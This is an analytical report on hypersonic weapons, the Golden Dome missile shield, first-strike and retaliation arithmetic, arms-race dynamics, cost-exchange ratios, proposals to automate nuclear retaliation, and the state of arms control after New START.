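Chinese leaders in this position would also have to think about American interceptors. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe how the United States would try to limit the damage from a nuclear war with China. It would attack China's nuclear forces and the command systems needed to launch them, then use missile defences against any surviving warheads that China fired.

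A shield too thin to stop a full attack might therefore stop whatever a first strike leaves. Take a country with 400 warheads, facing a rival whose shield can stop 50. The number that get through is

N(1 − k) − D

where N is the number of warheads, k is the share destroyed in the first strike, and D is the number the shield can stop. (If the result is negative, none get through.)

| Warheads at the start | Destroyed in the first strike | Survive | Get past a shield that stops 50 |
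|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 400 | 350 |
| 400 | 80% | 80 | 30 |
| 400 | 90% | 40 | 0 |
| 600 | 90% | 60 | 10 |
| 1,500 | 90% | 150 | 100 |

Against a force of 400 warheads, the shield could stop the whole retaliation only if the first strike destroyed at least 87.5 per cent of them. Accurate gliders could raise the share destroyed. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, calculates that American hypersonic weapons that met their accuracy goals would destroy missile silos about as well as nuclear ballistic missiles do. Russia and China might find such a conventional attack especially hard to deter. Acton and colleagues report that both countries worry that a threat of nuclear retaliation might not be believed.

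Such an attack would need a lot of missiles. China's densest silo field alone has 110 silos, so hitting each one once would take more than a third of the 300 hypersonic missiles in the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate. Mobile launchers are harder to hit than silos. In 1991 American aircraft flew almost 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Better satellites and image-recognition software may have made mobile launchers easier to find since then, but they can still move while the glider is in flight.

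The example also assumes that the shield stops every warhead up to its limit. If it instead had a 96 per cent chance of stopping each of the 40 surviving warheads, 1.6 would get through on average, and there would be about an 80 per cent chance that at least one did, a risk no sane president would take by starting a nuclear war.

China may worry anyway, because a cautious American planner has to allow for the shield failing, while a cautious Chinese planner has to allow for it working. According to Wieninger (2025), China's increase from about two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War to about eight dozen by 2021 probably reflected this concern. Yet China had also lived with doubt about its ability to retaliate, which Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, found "far from assured" after modelling nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United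 States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concludes that Beijing does not need much certainty to feel that it can deter an attack.

### Launching early, dispersing and delegating

If a country doubts that it could retaliate effectively after a first strike, it can launch on warning. In the example, all 400 warheads would leave before the strike arrived and 350 would get through, but leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

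In 2020 Acton judged that only Russia and the United States had the equipment and procedures to launch on warning. China appeared to be considering it, and Acton thought it more likely to adopt the posture temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. The Indian think tank ORF has since called a Chinese shift to launch on warning "probable". A temporary posture would reduce the danger in peacetime, but it would begin in a crisis, when an alarm is easiest to believe, and crews would have had less practice.

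Dispersing mobile missiles and bombers is safer, since it doesn't require anyone to fire. If it cut the share of warheads destroyed from 90 to 70 per cent, 120 would survive and 70 would get past the shield. But from outside, dispersal looks much like preparation for an attack. Acton and colleagues also describe a more dangerous step that Russia might take if the United States attacked its early-warning satellites. Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars detected an attack or were also destroyed.

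Leaders can also delegate authority to retaliate, which makes it more likely that someone will be able to fire the surviving warheads if the capital is destroyed. *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, an article about hypersonic weapons, warns that short decision times might lead states to decentralise control in this way or let commanders retaliate without higher approval. More people could then start a nuclear war, and some would be junior officers who knew little about what was happening elsewhere.

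### Automating retaliation

A government could also delegate the decision to a machine. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own version of the Soviet Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike might cripple the command system before anyone could order a reply. Lowther and McGiffin proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

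A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack if nobody can give the order. Automating the order solves only that problem, because a machine cannot launch missiles that the first strike has destroyed. Launching on warning could save them, but a false alarm could then start a war. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet system did, avoids many false alarms but saves no missiles in the silos under attack. There would usually be time for a surviving official to order the launch of the remaining missiles, such as those on submarines at sea.

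Automation might also help an aggressor. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that Dead Hand was basically defensive, since it was meant to guarantee retaliation. A country could instead invade a neighbour and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if anyone came to the neighbour's aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Taking the decision away from humans might make it more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

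Three survey experiments tested this idea, with 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. The scenario then added an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version and the MPs read both.

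| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People were less willing to cross the line | Yes: 20% strongly opposed it, against 11% | Not statistically significant | Yes: support fell by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

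The first survey told people that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". The later surveys left this out, which may explain some of the weaker results. Oddly, automation made MPs less willing to defy the threat without making them think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason or bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

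A drop of 9 points among 117 MPs is only about ten people, and answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. In the survey's scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and the target might suspect a hidden off switch. The results show that automated threats could tempt a reckless leader, but they are weak evidence that such threats would work.

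The objections to building such a system are much stronger. Like nuclear warning software, it would have no real attacks to learn from, and an enemy or a third party might hack it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider and colleagues in which players could attack the other side's nuclear command network through a cyber weakness. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched nuclear weapons.

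An automated threat is believable only if its owner cannot easily call it off, which also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a NATO aircraft strayed across the line, or the sensors wrongly reported that one had, Putin might want to hold fire and be unable to. Even Cox and Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear deterrence, insist on a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz also stress that their results do not justify automating a launch.

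### Why the danger may be smaller

Defences could slow a crisis down. Acton writes that leaders who think a nuclear missile is coming can essentially either do nothing or launch before it lands, and mentions interception only in a note. Supporters of missile defence would give interception more weight, at least against a small or accidental attack. The best argument for letting interceptors fire automatically is that a fast interception may remove the pressure to retaliate quickly.

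The argument assumes that the attack is small, that leaders believe it is, and that the interceptors are reasonably accurate. The test record of the American ground-based system suggests that four interceptors would probably stop a single simple missile. A few dozen interceptors could provide that level of protection, which would be useful against North Korea or a stray Russian missile. Thousands of interceptors would add little in such a case but would greatly increase a rival's fear of losing its second strike.

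Protecting the national leadership might discourage a decapitation strike, which the first stage of Golden Dome is partly meant to counter. An attacker might hope to kill the president with a few missiles, and a small defence around Washington could stop them. Such a defence would leave most American cities exposed, so it would do little to reduce Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. It might also weaken the case for delegating launch authority or automating launch, since leaders who expect to survive have less need to do either. The interceptors would have to stop fast, manoeuvring missiles fired from nearby, and no test has yet shown that they can.

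Montgomery and Yoshihara (2023), in *Speeding Toward Instability?*, a study for the Washington think tank CSBA, doubt that decapitation is a promising strategy. Unless the attacker also destroys most of the enemy's nuclear weapons, killing the leaders only delays retaliation, especially against a country like the United States that has well-developed plans for replacing them. If attackers understand this, a shield over the capital adds only a little deterrence, but it matters more if they are desperate or overconfident.

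Hypersonic weapons might make deterrence more stable by evading missile defences. If ten of the 40 surviving warheads in the example were on gliders that the interceptors could not reach, those ten would get through, and the rival would have much less reason to strike first. This is plausible today, because the American interceptors built to stop intercontinental missiles cannot engage anything in the atmosphere. Retaliating against a city also does not require great accuracy. But the gliders must first survive the attack, and a glider in a silo is as easy to hit as any other missile there. The rival must also believe that the gliders are meant for retaliation. In 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the American military, said China's new nuclear forces "look like a first-use weapon."

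Short warning times existed before hypersonic weapons. A ballistic missile launched from a submarine 2,000 km away can arrive in about 11 minutes, sooner than a glider fired from the same distance. Montgomery and Yoshihara quote a Chinese writer who concludes that nuclear hypersonic weapons are no better than intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles at preventing retaliation, unless they can destroy the enemy's whole second-strike force.

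This is a good argument about speed, but it assumes that leaders had learned to live with short warning. In the 1980s the United States put Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that the missiles could paralyse their command system before they could respond. Mikhail Gorbachev later compared them to "a pistol held to our head". This fear made a ban on such missiles more attractive and contributed to a treaty. Speed aside, conventional gliders differ from submarine-launched nuclear missiles because commanders might actually fire dozens of them in a regional war, and the other side would have to interpret each launch.

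Montgomery and Yoshihara's main reason for optimism is that China's arsenal is growing. China has about 600 warheads and is heading for around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Not all of them can reach the United States, but a force of that size would be much harder to disarm, as the last row of the table of surviving warheads suggests. Beijing would therefore feel less pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Montgomery and Yoshihara worry more about China's shorter-range nuclear missiles, including hypersonic ones, which it might use to threaten American bases and allies and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

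Their optimism depends on whether the new weapons could survive an attack. Many are going into silos, which accurate gliders might destroy, although destroying a larger force would still take many more gliders. It also depends on Chinese leaders feeling as safe as the size of their arsenal would justify. Montgomery and Yoshihara expect that a more secure Chinese arsenal would let the United States attack missile bases and command posts that it might otherwise spare for fear of escalation. If Chinese leaders were less confident in their arsenal than American planners assumed, these attacks would be the most likely to frighten them.

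## The arms race between missiles and defences

A larger Chinese arsenal may make China's leaders feel safer, but it also gives US officials a reason to want more interceptors. If those interceptors lead China to build more warheads, the two countries are in an action–reaction arms race, in which each side arms because the other does. A country can also arm for reasons of its own, such as a regional war it expects to fight, prestige, or pressure from defence companies that want orders.

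In the 1930s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations that separate these causes. In simplified form, they say that two countries' forces settle where

x = ky + g and y = lx + h

Here x might be China's warheads and y American interceptors. g and h are the number of weapons each country would build if the other had none, and k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other. If g and h are both 100 and k and l are both 0.5, each side ends up with 200 weapons, twice as many as it would have built if the other had none. If the United States stops reacting, it has 100 and China has 150. If k and l are both 1 or more, both forces keep growing without limit.

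Nobody can measure k directly, but timing and design offer clues. If a state is reacting to a rival, its programme should begin or speed up after the rival's move, and its new weapon should be designed to counter the rival's system. Internal planning documents and testimony are better evidence than speeches, because a leader who wants a weapon anyway has an incentive to blame a rival for it.

### The treaty and the withdrawal

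The best-documented reaction to missile defences is the American response to Soviet work on them in the 1960s. Sankaran (2025) writes in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* that Pentagon planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, a Soviet defence better than the highest intelligence estimates. The Pentagon's research chief told the Senate in 1968 that the United States had acquired missiles with several independently aimed warheads to stay ahead of anything the Soviets might do. By then American forces could destroy half the Soviet population and 80 per cent of Soviet industry, more than the 20 and 50 per cent the Pentagon had decided were enough for deterrence. The United States also wanted multiple warheads because they were a cheap way to cover more targets.

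The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to try to remove this pressure. It allowed each country to defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the defence down in 1976 after a few months. The treaty also banned developing and testing space-based interceptors, so Golden Dome's orbital layer would have violated it.

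The treaty was based on the reasoning that if neither country could block the other's retaliation, neither would gain by striking first or need extra warheads to get through a shield. But limiting defences did not stop the growth in offensive weapons. The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own missiles, and its strategic warheads roughly quadrupled in number between 1972 and the late 1980s.

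American interest in a national shield also survived the treaty. FPRI (2026) traces space-based interceptors to a 1961 Air Force programme. It describes Brilliant Pebbles, which came out of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, as more or less the same idea as Golden Dome's interceptors, 35 years earlier.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so the following June. Bush argued that the treaty prevented a defence against terrorists and rogue states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two presidents agreed to cut their deployed warheads. But Russia responded the day after the withdrawal took effect by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental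 missiles.

Russian objections grew as the United States built more missile defences. In 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev warned of a new arms race over American plans for interceptors in Romania and Poland. American officials replied that the SM-3 interceptor was too slow, and in the wrong place, to catch Russian intercontinental missiles. Yet in 2020 a newer version of the SM-3 hit an intercontinental-range target. Sankaran calls this "technology creep", meaning that engineers keep improving a system until it can do more than its official purpose. A cautious Russian planner could fairly conclude that American assurances about an interceptor will not hold for the next model.

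### What Russia, China and the United States built

Russia had studied hypersonic weapons since the 1980s but sped up its work in response to the American withdrawal and the new defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025). Putin gave this reason in March 2018, saying that unchecked American defences would lead to "the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". Reagan's missile defence programme also began in the 1980s, so Russia's early start does not prove that it would have built the weapons anyway.

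Avangard, Russia's intercontinental glide vehicle, rides on the SS-19 missile, which can carry six ordinary warheads but only one glider. Even if the glider always gets through, it is the better load only against a defence that stops more than five of every six ballistic warheads. The 44 American ground-based interceptors could stop only a far smaller share of a large Russian attack. Avangard therefore makes little sense as an answer to today's defences, but it could be insurance against much larger ones. Russia might also want it for prestige or, as some American analysts suggest, for a quick first strike on a few important targets.

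China's DF-17, which carries a glide vehicle, has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km and cannot reach the mainland United States. It therefore makes more sense as a way to attack bases and ships protected by Patriot, THAAD and the US Navy than as a response to the interceptors in Alaska. The glider that China tested in 2021, on a rocket that first put it into orbit, is more likely to be a reaction to American homeland defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, experts say such a weapon could approach over the South Pole and avoid sensors that watch the northern route.

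China's nuclear build-up is harder to explain as a simple reaction to American defences. The United States has had interceptors in Alaska since 2004, yet China kept its nuclear stockpile at a few hundred warheads until about 2020 and then tripled it. American defences may have worried Beijing all along, but they don't explain why it waited so long. Worsening relations with Washington, the prospect of a war over Taiwan and more accurate American conventional weapons probably mattered too.

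The United States began work on conventional gliders in the early 2000s, before Russia or China had fielded any, because it wanted to hit distant targets quickly. Its rivals' progress later sped up the work. Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, complained to Congress in 2018 that the country had no systems to threaten Russia and China "in a corresponding manner". This was an odd reaction, since an American glider cannot shoot down a Chinese one. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, declined to call the rivalry an arms race and said it was a competition like any other.

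The competition is growing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* that the US Army plans to buy 4,500 intermediate-range glide missiles by 2031. American gliders have so far been conventionally armed, but Liang also reports plans to test a nuclear warhead's fuze in a hypersonic test vehicle in 2028. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Hypersonic Nuclear Weapon Is Already On its Way* finds hints in budget documents that the Air Force's next intercontinental warhead will manoeuvre. It would probably be a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle rather than a glider, and the documents do not explicitly state that it will be hypersonic.

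| Country | Main hypersonic weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Dark Eagle (Army glide vehicle) and a Navy version; HACM (Air Force cruise missile) | Successful test of the shared Army–Navy missile in March 2026; first Army battery close to complete that month; HACM entering procurement |
| Russia | Avangard (glide vehicle); Tsirkon (cruise missile) | Avangard in service since December 2019, in small numbers; Tsirkon used against Ukraine |
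| China | DF-17 (with glide vehicle); a longer-range glide vehicle | DF-17 in service; longer-range glider tested in 2021 |
| North Korea | Hwasong-8 and Hwasong-16B (with glide vehicles) | Flight tests since 2021; performance and deployment uncertain |
| India | Long-range anti-ship glide missile; scramjet cruise missile | Long-range flight test in November 2024; scramjet in development |
| Japan | Hyper Velocity Gliding Projectile; hypersonic cruise missile | First deployment of the glider planned for early 2026; cruise missile in development |

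Japan is on both sides of the contest, because it is also developing the rocket motors for the American Glide Phase Interceptor.

### Reactions to Golden Dome

Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome in May 2025. Later that month China urged the United States to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign American matter that would require talks on strategic stability. In October 2025 Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which could avoid a missile shield. Russia did not start developing these weapons in response to Golden Dome, since Putin had unveiled both in 2018.

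On 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The declaration does not mention missile defence. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three announced no timetable for the dialogue or plans for arms-control talks.

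The known reactions to Golden Dome are mostly protests and weapons programmes that were already under way. This is only weak evidence that the shield is harmless, because the United States has no interceptors in orbit yet and new missiles take years to build.

### Who pays more for the next missile

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, proposed a test for any missile defence: adding to it had to cost less than the missiles needed to overcome the addition. Otherwise a rival could cancel every improvement for less than it cost. The cost-exchange ratio is

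nI / A

where n is the number of interceptors the defender must add for each new missile, I is the price of an interceptor and A is the price of the missile. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker.

Russian and Chinese prices are secret, so this comparison uses American ones. Liang puts the current cost of a Dark Eagle missile at roughly $39 million. The Army's plan to buy 4,500 for $10.1 billion implies $2.2 million each, so the Army either expects the price to fall sharply or will have to raise its estimate. The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so two cost $8 million. That is 0.2 times the price of a $39 million glider and 3.6 times the price of a $2.2 million one, so whether the defence costs less than the attack depends on how cheaply the attacker can build.

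The ratio gets worse for the defender if there are several places to protect. Suppose ten bases are too far apart to share Patriot batteries, and the defender cannot tell which one the next glider will attack. Keeping two interceptors ready at each base means buying 20 for $80 million, which is more than even the $39 million glider costs. An interceptor that could protect all ten bases would remove the need for separate stocks, which is the economic case for intercepting gliders earlier in flight. At two shots per glider, each interceptor would have to cost less than $19.5 million for the pair to cost less than today's glider, and less than $1.1 million for the planned one.

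Intercontinental missiles are even harder to defend against at a reasonable price. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* reports that a field of 60 midcourse interceptors would cost about $15 billion to build and equip, or $250 million per interceptor. Firing four at one missile therefore uses $1 billion worth of interceptors. By comparison, the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that Sentinel, the next American intercontinental missile, would cost about $141 billion for some 650 missiles and their silos and command centres, or a little over $200 million per missile.

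The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives a total cost of $1.191 trillion for the whole shield. More than 60 per cent of that goes on a layer of orbital interceptors that can engage ten missiles at once, which is about $70 billion for each of those ten missiles.

| Added missile | Cost to attacker | Cost to defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider at today's price, one base | $39 million | $8 million | 0.2 |
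| Glider at the planned price, one base | $2.2 million | $8 million | 3.6 |
| Glider at today's price, ten bases | $39 million | $80 million | 2.1 |
| Intercontinental missile, ground-based interceptors | About $215 million | About $1 billion | About 5 |
| Intercontinental missile, interceptors in space | About $215 million | About $70 billion | More than 300 |

The last row is a rough estimate. The defender's figure includes 20 years of operation and some one-off development costs, and the satellites could engage missiles launched after the first ten. But correcting for these would still leave the ratio of 300 far above 1.

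A defence that costs more than the attack it stops may still be worth having. Spending $8 million to stop a $2.2 million missile is a good bargain if the missile would have destroyed a $100 million aircraft. The United States also has an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so it can afford to spend five dollars for every dollar North Korea spends, though it cannot afford to do the same against China.

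### Two prices for Golden Dome

The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of a national missile defence at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while General Guetlein puts Golden Dome at $185 billion over 10 years. The estimates differ because they cover different systems as well as different periods.

In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office explains that it designed its own shield to match the president's order because the Pentagon had not disclosed which systems it would deploy or how many of each. The design has interceptors in space, two ground-based layers covering wide areas, and a regional layer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the regional layer has 35 new sites to defend against hypersonic and cruise missiles. The budget office's report describes the design as "one illustrative approach" rather than an estimate of a specific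 proposal, according to AP's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

Guetlein objects that outsiders "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports that he also said the Congressional Budget Office had not consulted his staff. But the Arms Control Association quotes the budget office's head of national security analysis as saying that the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings. Guetlein may well have a cheaper design, but outsiders can't check its price while he keeps it secret.

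Without the space-based interceptors, the budget office's total would fall below $480 billion, still more than twice Guetlein's figure of $185 billion. His ten-year estimate would also omit most of the cost of replacing satellites that last about five years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told ISS Tracker there was "no way" to fit a useful number of orbital interceptors into $185 billion. If Harrison is right, Guetlein's budget would pay for a much smaller shield than the president ordered.

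Even the smaller sum was in doubt in late 2026. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. For 2027 the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the ordinary budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, indicated in September that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come.

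In November Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead, and demanded an independent cost estimate. Their bill provides far more, $32 billion, for additional interceptors, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the government was running on a continuing resolution at the time, a stopgap that restricts new spending, and that the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under it. Guetlein had warned in August that the uncertainty put the programme at risk, but his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the office was "not concerned" because the earlier money was already under contract.

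### What AI adds to the race

AI could make each successful interception cheaper. There is documentation of its use in missile tracking, but not of any savings. In simulations by Gaudet and colleagues, machine learning raised an interceptor's success rate from 40 to 62 per cent. As a rough estimate based on those rates, a defender who could fire one interceptor at a time would need an average of 1.6 per missile destroyed, down from 2.5. At $4 million per interceptor, the cost per missile destroyed would fall from $10 million to about $6.5 million, which is still about three times the planned price of a Dark Eagle.

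The attacker could also use AI to design missiles faster or to find decoys that fool the defender's software. Researchers have shown that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. A weapons designer might look for an equivalent, such as a coating or a wobble that makes the software classify a balloon as a warhead. There is no public evidence that any country has done this, and the designer would need a good imitation of the defender's software to test decoys against. Russia and China may not need AI's help, since Stein and colleagues think both could already easily develop highly effective countermeasures to space-based interceptors.

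The race could also push governments to hand more decisions to machines. The pressure to automate because missiles are fast is well documented. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who suggested in 2019 that command systems might need autonomous functions to cope with the speed and unpredictability of hypersonic weapons, and Emil Michael and Guetlein have since made similar arguments. But the claim that a country must automate its missile defence because a rival might do so first is conjecture and a weaker argument than it sounds.

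When two armed drones meet, the one that decides faster may destroy the other, so each side has a direct reason to match the other's speed. Missile defence is different because one country's interceptors do not fight the other's. If China let its interceptors fire by themselves, American crews would still have as much time as before to stop a Chinese missile. The pressure to automate would be indirect. Better Chinese defences might lead the United States to fire larger salvos, which China might then need more automation to handle. Officials may still cite Chinese automation to win support for their own, but their argument would be about prestige or general progress in AI, not reaction times.

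### Whether rivals would have built anyway

Supporters of Golden Dome say, correctly, that Russia and China were expanding their forces before President Trump ordered it in January 2025. Russia put Avangard into service in 2019, and China's warhead numbers began to climb around 2020. Golden Dome therefore did not start the arms race, but the dates do not rule out that earlier American missile defence did, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, long before either build-up.

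In 2022 the Pentagon forecast that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, which provides a baseline for judging Golden Dome's effect on China's arsenal. If China stops near that number, supporters can say that the shield made little difference. A much larger arsenal would strengthen critics' case that the shield drove China to build more, though a crisis over Taiwan in the meantime could also prompt a larger buildup.

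Supporters also argue that a government that could protect its cities but chooses not to is morally responsible for the people who die. Reagan asked in 1983 whether it would not be "better to save lives than to avenge them". This is a strong argument for a defence against North Korea, which has few missiles and little money to build more. It is weaker for a defence against Russia or China, because that defence could not fully protect cities. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that even the $1.2 trillion system it assessed "would not be an impenetrable shield", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*.

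If China has 400 warheads and an American shield can stop 50, the shield's value depends on how China responds. If China does not respond, the shield may save millions of lives. If it adds 50 warheads because of the shield, 400 can still get through and the United States has spent the money for nothing. If it adds 80, 430 can get through, and American cities are worse off than they were without a shield. But if China was going to add those 80 anyway, the shield reduces the number from 480 to 430. Supporters are in effect betting that the shield will prompt China to add few warheads. In the 1960s, American planners armed against a better defence than the Soviet Union ever built, which is a reason to fear a larger reaction.

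## Arms control and rules on human control

A treaty could limit Chinese warheads and American interceptors together, but nobody is negotiating one. At the end of 2026, no agreement limits how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy, and none has ever limited China's.

### The end of New START

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Silos can be counted from satellite images, but only an inspector at the missile can check how many warheads it carries.

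Whether New START covered a glide vehicle depended on the missile that carried it. Heller (2026), in *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law*, a paper for the Danish defence ministry, reports that the United States and Russia both thought the treaty did not cover glide vehicles as a class, because its definitions refer to weapons that follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. Avangard still counted because it rides on the SS-19, an intercontinental missile that the treaty already limited, and Russia showed the system to American inspectors in 2019. The treaty never covered shorter-range weapons such as Dark Eagle and the Tsirkon.

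Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state television. Washington was not interested and wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

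In July Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of wanting to act without restrictions. He said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some bombers back to carrying nuclear weapons. Gatilov is not a neutral source, but the treaty's expiry made both steps legal. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

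The three-power declaration in Shenzhen that November did not fill the gap. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that its line that nobody can win a nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Reuters reports that China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

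The loss of inspections could also lead American planners to ask for more missile interceptors. An SS-19 can carry six ordinary warheads or one glider, and planners who can only count silos may assume there are six warheads in each.

### Export controls and space law

Three voluntary arrangements restrain the missile trade, and China belongs to none of them. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agree to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but have more discretion over systems with smaller payloads. Heller thinks many hypersonic weapons may fall into the second group, because their conventional warheads are light or they destroy the target by impact alone. The 143 states that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct agree to show restraint and openness about ballistic missiles, so the code covers a glider's booster more clearly than the glider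 itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members control exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses, and one of its categories, written for rail guns, might also cover gliders.

None of these measures stops a country from building its own missile. Heller's most practical suggestion is to list hypersonic weapons by name in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which has the strictest export rules. This could slow the spread to new countries, but North Korea, India and Japan already have programmes. A broader treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let a few countries keep hypersonic weapons and require the rest to give up a weapon that, unlike a nuclear bomb, they could expect to use.

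The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors, so Golden Dome's orbital layer would be legal now that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is no longer in force. The Chinese glider tested on an orbital rocket in 2021 did not break the Outer Space Treaty either, unless it carried a nuclear warhead, which nobody has suggested. A related 1972 convention makes countries liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground. A third country could therefore claim compensation if parts of an interceptor fell on it, but money would do little to remedy the harm if a warhead fell short and landed there.

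A mistaken interception could also be illegal. Heller argues that a state may use force in self-defence only if it is the target, so destroying a missile that was heading elsewhere would be an armed attack on the country that launched it, and that country could lawfully hit back. Other lawyers might dispute that the loss of one missile amounts to an armed attack. But a glider's destination can stay uncertain until its last few minutes, so a government that lets software fire early runs this legal risk.

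### Aiming at the wrong problem

Carrie Lee of the US Army War College argued in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, a 2022 article in the Texas National Security Review, that arms control could end up solving the wrong problem. She criticised reformers for proposing limits on hypersonic weapons before working out which of the weapons' features are dangerous.

Lee thinks the worst danger is a sudden regional attack. A few short-range hypersonic missiles could knock out air defences and open the way for slower missiles and aircraft, letting an aggressor seize territory before anyone responded. A cap on numbers would not prevent this, because a few missiles are enough. But long-range gliders such as Avangard may make nuclear war less likely by assuring Russia that it can retaliate through an American shield. Lee therefore prefers to ban or tightly limit short-range weapons and permit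 long-range ones. An agreement covering only long-range gliders, as a successor to New START most naturally would, might do more harm than good.

The general warning is sound, but parts of the argument are outdated or too simple. Lee expected high prices to limit the number of missiles, citing an estimate of $106 million for each Army missile. Liang's more recent figure is about $39 million, so price may restrain purchases less than Lee expected. Numbers matter a great deal for an attack on nuclear forces, since striking China's densest silo field alone would take more than a hundred missiles. Range is also an unreliable guide to a weapon's purpose. A long-range glider with a nuclear warhead may be meant for retaliation, while a conventional one with the same range, if accurate enough to destroy a silo, could help make retaliation impossible.

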